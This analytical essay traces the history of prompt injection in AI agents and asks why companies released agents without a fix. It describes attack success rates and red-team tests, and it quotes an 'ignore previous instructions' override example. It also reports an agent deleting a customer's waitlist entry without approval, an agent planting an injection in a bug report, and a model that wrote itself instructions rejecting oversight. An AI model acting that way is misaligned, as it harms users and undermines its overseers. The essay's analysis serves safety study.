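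| September 2022 | Developers | Goodside and Willison make it public | Plugins, Operator, Atlas |
| February 2023 | Academic researchers | Greshake and colleagues describe indirect injection | Plugins, Operator, Atlas |
| By March 2023 | Laboratory | OpenAI's testers find injections in plugins | Plugins, Operator, Atlas |
| April 2023 | Developer | Willison proposes splitting an assistant into two models | Operator, Atlas |
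| August 2023 | UK government | David C warns that the flaw may be inherent | Operator, Atlas |
| By autumn 2023 | Standards body | OWASP ranks the flaw first | Operator, Atlas |
| 2024 | Laboratories | Microsoft publishes spotlighting and OpenAI the instruction hierarchy | Operator, Atlas |
| January 2025 | US government | CAISI publishes an adaptive test | Operator, Atlas |
| Spring 2025 | Laboratory and academic researchers | Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich present CaMeL | Atlas |
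| October 2025 | Laboratories and others | Nasr and colleagues break 12 defences | Atlas |
| Late 2025 | Adviser to buyers | Gartner recommends a ban on AI browsers | None |
| January 2026 | US government | CAISI requests advice on agent security | None |
| May 2026 | Five governments | Six agencies publish joint guidance | None |

### Why was no fix ready?

Prompt injection may be impossible to fix in present models. David C raised that possibility in 2023 and was more pessimistic by December 2025, when he wrote that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

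Image recognition offers a discouraging precedent. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a classifier name the wrong object. Researchers have been proposing and breaking defences ever since, and there is still no general solution. If prompt injection is the same kind of problem, three years of warning were unlikely to be enough to solve it.

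With SQL injection, by contrast, programmers had a reliable fix in the parameterised query, but many websites were slow to use it. As with image recognition, nobody knows how to make the model itself immune to prompt injection. But as with SQL injection, ordinary software can prevent some of the damage, and companies were slow to build such software into agents. Willison proposed his two-model design a month after the plugins came out, but the results from CaMeL, which builds on a similar idea, weren't presented until two years later. The lack of a complete solution doesn't explain that delay. Combining the two histories is an inference, and David C himself warns against pushing the SQL comparison too far.

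Poor tests may have hidden the size of the problem. In January 2025, CAISI tested the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released with computer use, one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks using some of the tasks in a simulated office account and tried them on the remaining tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking accounts.

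CAISI also tested five attacks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. Making 25 attempts at each instead of one raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 per cent.

Anyone who relied on the 11 per cent figure would have badly misjudged that agent. Weak tests probably also encouraged researchers to keep publishing defences that couldn't withstand a determined attacker. But weak tests don't explain why the makers released agents, because the makers' own figures for Operator and the Chrome pilot were already bad.

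The makers also argued that they needed real products to learn from. OpenAI said in 2023 that it was releasing plugins to study "their real-world use, impact, and safety and alignment challenges". The argument holds for some flaws. Nobody could have found the approved Microsoft address that EchoLeak used without examining Copilot, and Greshake and colleagues couldn't test Copilot or the plugins because they had no access.

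This explanation is weaker for the general problem. Greshake and colleagues predicted most of the later attacks using a mock application, and CaMeL's developers tested their design on simulated accounts. OpenAI used a simulator to find the attack that made Atlas send a resignation letter, though it says it also learns from attacks it observes on its users. Outside researchers needed access to the products, but the makers could have given them access without releasing the products to the public.

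Competition also helps explain the timing. Anthropic considered its safety work on browser agents urgent because other companies were already releasing theirs. OpenAI reportedly delayed Operator over prompt injection and resented Anthropic's earlier launch, which suggests that waiting was a competitive disadvantage. In late 2023, RedMonk asked Willison about the industry's slow response, and he doubted that people would take the flaw seriously before an attack made headlines. He said that a researcher who finds a security hole can usually tell the developer how to fix it, but with prompt injection he could only tell people not to build things, and he regretted having to do so.

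Part of the problem had a simple fix. Blocking images from outside addresses would have closed the leak that Johann Rehberger reported in April 2023. OpenAI took eight months to begin checking the addresses, and a lack of scientific ideas can't explain that delay.

Weak liability may have contributed, because the makers didn't necessarily pay when an attack succeeded. In its December 2025 post on Atlas, OpenAI lists precautions for users but doesn't offer to cover their losses. But there is no direct evidence that any company released an agent sooner because it expected to avoid the cost.

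### Rehberger and the normalisation of deviance

Rehberger also explains the continued releases as "normalization of deviance", the sociologist Diane Vaughan's phrase for how an organisation comes to accept departures from its own safety rules. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, engineers had data showing that seals eroded more in the cold, but earlier flights had succeeded despite the damage. In Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Rehberger argues that AI companies are making a similar mistake when they treat the absence of a successful attack as evidence of security. Each shortcut that causes no trouble becomes normal, and competition encourages the next one.

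Adam Shostack, a specialist in anticipating security threats, endorsed the essay. In *Secure By Design roundup*, Shostack (2026) connected it with Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", failures to be expected in complex systems. Willison (2025) found the essay thought-provoking because he had been wondering whether anyone would care about prompt injection without a case of serious economic harm. He predicted that coding agents would have their own Challenger disaster in 2026.

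The account fits OpenAI's 2025 releases quite well. The company limited Operator's audience for safety reasons, then offered ChatGPT agent to many more people although it considered the overall risk higher. The account fits Anthropic's Chrome extension less well, because Anthropic tested new protections before each expansion. Both companies also published warnings about the flaw at launch, whereas Vaughan's concept is about people who stop noticing that they are taking a risk.

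By August 2026 the disaster Willison had predicted had not happened, and he hoped to be proved wrong. In June he described a challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to extract a secret from his OpenClaw agent by email. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. Better models may be part of the reason there had been no disaster. But later in August Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code's auto mode that he said worked 80 per cent of the time. The agent ran a malicious file without following any instruction from the attacker's website, so Willison accepted a reader's objection that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, though the distinction may not matter to a user whose computer has been taken over.

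The evidence suggests that the nature of the models prevented a complete fix, and that competition and small losses best explain why companies released agents anyway. Poor tests and limited access slowed work on a fix. This weighting is a judgement based on the order of events, because the companies haven't published the discussions behind their release decisions.

### Is prompt injection like an online scam?

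The Decoder called OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams misleading, because scams exploit people's inattention, trust and hurry, whereas prompt injection exploits the design of the model. It also objected to the implication that it is acceptable for agents to be fooled because people are fooled too and still use the internet.

Schneier on Security gives another reason to doubt the comparison. If a drive-through customer ordered a burger and then told the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the cash drawer, any worker would refuse, yet language models have complied with requests just as crude. The best models now resist most such requests, but the example shows that someone can be easy to deceive in one way and very hard to deceive in another.

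OpenAI's comparison with scams is useful as a forecast, since attackers will probably keep finding new injections and makers will keep blocking them. It is less useful for deciding how much risk to accept. A scammer deals with a different person each time, while millions of users may have agents that run on the same model, so one good injection could work on many of them. The Decoder is right that users can't repair the model, but its demand for a technical fix assumes that one exists.

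The comparison also supports stricter limits than OpenAI placed on Atlas. A company may cap the refunds an employee can issue in case a customer lies, but an agent that could read and send email from a logged-in account had much broader powers.

### The case for a period of tools

Prompt injection is relevant to the wider debate over whether developers should delay agents. Some researchers would prefer a "tool period" in which AI mostly answers questions and drafts text but takes few actions of its own. During that time, people could benefit from AI while they worked on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and on laws and institutions to govern AI.

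Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made a detailed case for AI of this kind in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They fear that current training methods could produce agents that deceive people and escape human control. Their alternative is a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One generates theories to explain observations, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both track their uncertainty. The system would have no goals of its own in the world. Researchers could use it to speed up science, including AI safety research, and to check actions proposed by any agents that others built.

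A Scientist AI is more ambitious than a chatbot without tools. Bengio and colleagues object to training AI to imitate or please people, which is how companies make chatbots. ChatGPT took few actions in late 2022, but because it was trained this way, it was not a Scientist AI.

The writer Gwern Branwen had already argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that such restraint would be hard to maintain. He thought agents were worth more because a tool has to wait for a person to approve and carry out each step. Agents may also become more capable, because they can choose which information to gather, which experiments to run and how to use their computing time. A company or country that kept to tools would risk losing to a competitor that used agents.

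Events after ChatGPT's release support the economic half of his argument. OpenAI announced plugins less than four months later, explaining that users had been asking for them since the launch and that many developers were trying similar ideas. Very little stood in the way. OpenAI pointed out that a language model can only produce text, but that the text can contain instructions for "another process" to follow. Any competent programmer could write that process. Anthropic later replaced most of Claude Code's approval requests with a classifier, partly because people were approving almost everything. Human approval was the bottleneck Gwern had described.

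The case counts against relying on a tool period, because extra time did not by itself oblige anyone to act. The warning was clear, public and early, but companies still released agents without a general fix, and most of the government advice came after the releases.

This history also offers some support for delay. Between OpenAI's releases of plugins and Atlas, researchers built realistic tests and several safer designs, and models became more resistant to prompt injection. If OpenAI had released something like Atlas in March 2023, attackers would have faced a weaker model and fewer protections. Agents' limited access in the early years is also one likely reason the known losses are small. These are inferences about events that didn't happen, but they suggest the time had some value even though nobody planned how to use it.

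The case can't show what a deliberate tool period would achieve. No company or government had agreed to keep AI to answering and drafting between 2022 and 2025, and the laboratories were building agents throughout. Agents arrived late partly because they weren't yet good enough to sell. The benefits of waiting are also impossible to separate from the benefits of release, since makers learned from attacks on released products. Finally, this is a single case, and it is well known because the warning failed. A flaw that a company quietly fixed before release would attract much less attention.

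### How far does the case apply to misaligned AI?

Bengio and colleagues worry mainly about misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Such systems could cause harm without anyone trying to misuse them. Prompt injection usually requires an outside attacker, and the agent may have no harmful aim until it reads the attacker's text.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave a small example in August. To complete a user's task, an agent removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and it couldn't undo the change. Better resistance to injection wouldn't have prevented the removal, which the agency classed as goal misalignment.

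Prompt injection is also easier to learn from than misalignment, because a researcher can repeat an attack, show it to the maker and check whether a patch works. Most of the failures so far have been reversible, although stolen data can't be recalled and an email can't always be unsent. Makers could therefore release an agent, watch what went wrong and improve it. Learning through release is a much worse plan for a misaligned system, which might behave well during tests and cause harm later, perhaps on a scale that left no chance to try again.

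These differences make it hard to predict from this case how companies would use warnings about other dangers, and the arguments in both directions are speculative. Prompt injection was easy to demonstrate and study, so if companies used the warning poorly here, they might do even worse with a danger that is harder to detect. On the other hand, they may have accepted the risk because the likely losses were small, and might be more careful with a danger they considered catastrophic.

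The two problems can also overlap. Willison describes a July 2026 evaluation in which the UK AI Security Institute gave agents internet access and turned off some of their safety filters. One of the agents, Claude Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a real software project and hid a prompt injection in a bug report to mislead other coding agents. The attempt failed.

Willison also relays an OpenAI report about a model in training that summarised its work to save space. The model added instructions for itself to one summary, writing that it didn't answer to corporations or governments. OpenAI observed no change in its behaviour, and a later summary left the instructions out. A defence that looks for text from outsiders would have missed these instructions because the model wrote them itself.

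### When does warning time get used?

This one case suggests several conditions under which people would make better use of a warning, but no study has tested them as a set.

A maker needs to set its release criterion before it sees the test results. Anthropic wanted attack success rates "much closer to zero" before it expanded its Chrome pilot, but it didn't publish a number. It expanded the pilot after three months, and professional testers later got past the safeguards in place at the time of the expansion far more often than Anthropic's own test had suggested. A useful criterion would have specified the maximum success rate, the number of attempts and an outside team free to adapt its attacks.

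The size of the test matters too. In July 2026 a company called Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code for Anthropic with 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen. According to Willison, none of 720 attempts succeeded against the three newest models in auto mode. If all the attempts were independent, the highest success rate p that would still produce such a result 5 per cent of the time is given by

(1 − p)^720 = 0.05

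so p is about 0.4 per cent. But there were on average ten attempts per scenario, and attempts on the same scenario may well succeed or fail together. If the 72 scenarios are the real sample, the limit rises to about 4 per cent. To support a criterion of one success in 1,000, testers would need roughly 3,000 independent attempts without a success. Even then, the result would cover only the kinds of attack they had tried. Willison wrote about Rehberger's attack on auto mode less than three weeks after he had reported these figures.

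A company is also more likely to use warning time well if it bears the losses from its own release decisions. If OpenAI had to compensate Atlas users for successful injections, it would have to weigh those claims against the income from a broad release. This liability would work better for stolen money, which leaves a record, than for leaked data, because the victim may never learn of the leak or be able to trace it to the agent. Makers would therefore have to keep records of what an agent read and did.

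Protections help more people when they are on by default. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode blocks several routes for stolen data, but users have to turn it on. Willison welcomed the setting and pointed out that it implies ChatGPT's ordinary settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker. Dane Stuckey of OpenAI said that the mode wasn't meant for everyone, but that losing some useful features was worthwhile for people at higher risk. A maker could instead start everyone with narrow access and add powers as the agent passes tests for each one.

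Outside researchers need access before the public gets it. A small release to volunteers, such as Anthropic's pilot, provides some of this access, but researchers also need permission to publish what they find, and the maker needs enough time to act on it.

Finally, someone has to be able to refuse a release, and the refusal has to apply to competitors too, because a company that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. A regulator could set a common criterion, or large buyers could refuse any agent that failed one. David C's 2023 advice to keep language models away from customers' transactions was specific enough to serve as a first version of that criterion, but companies were free to ignore it.
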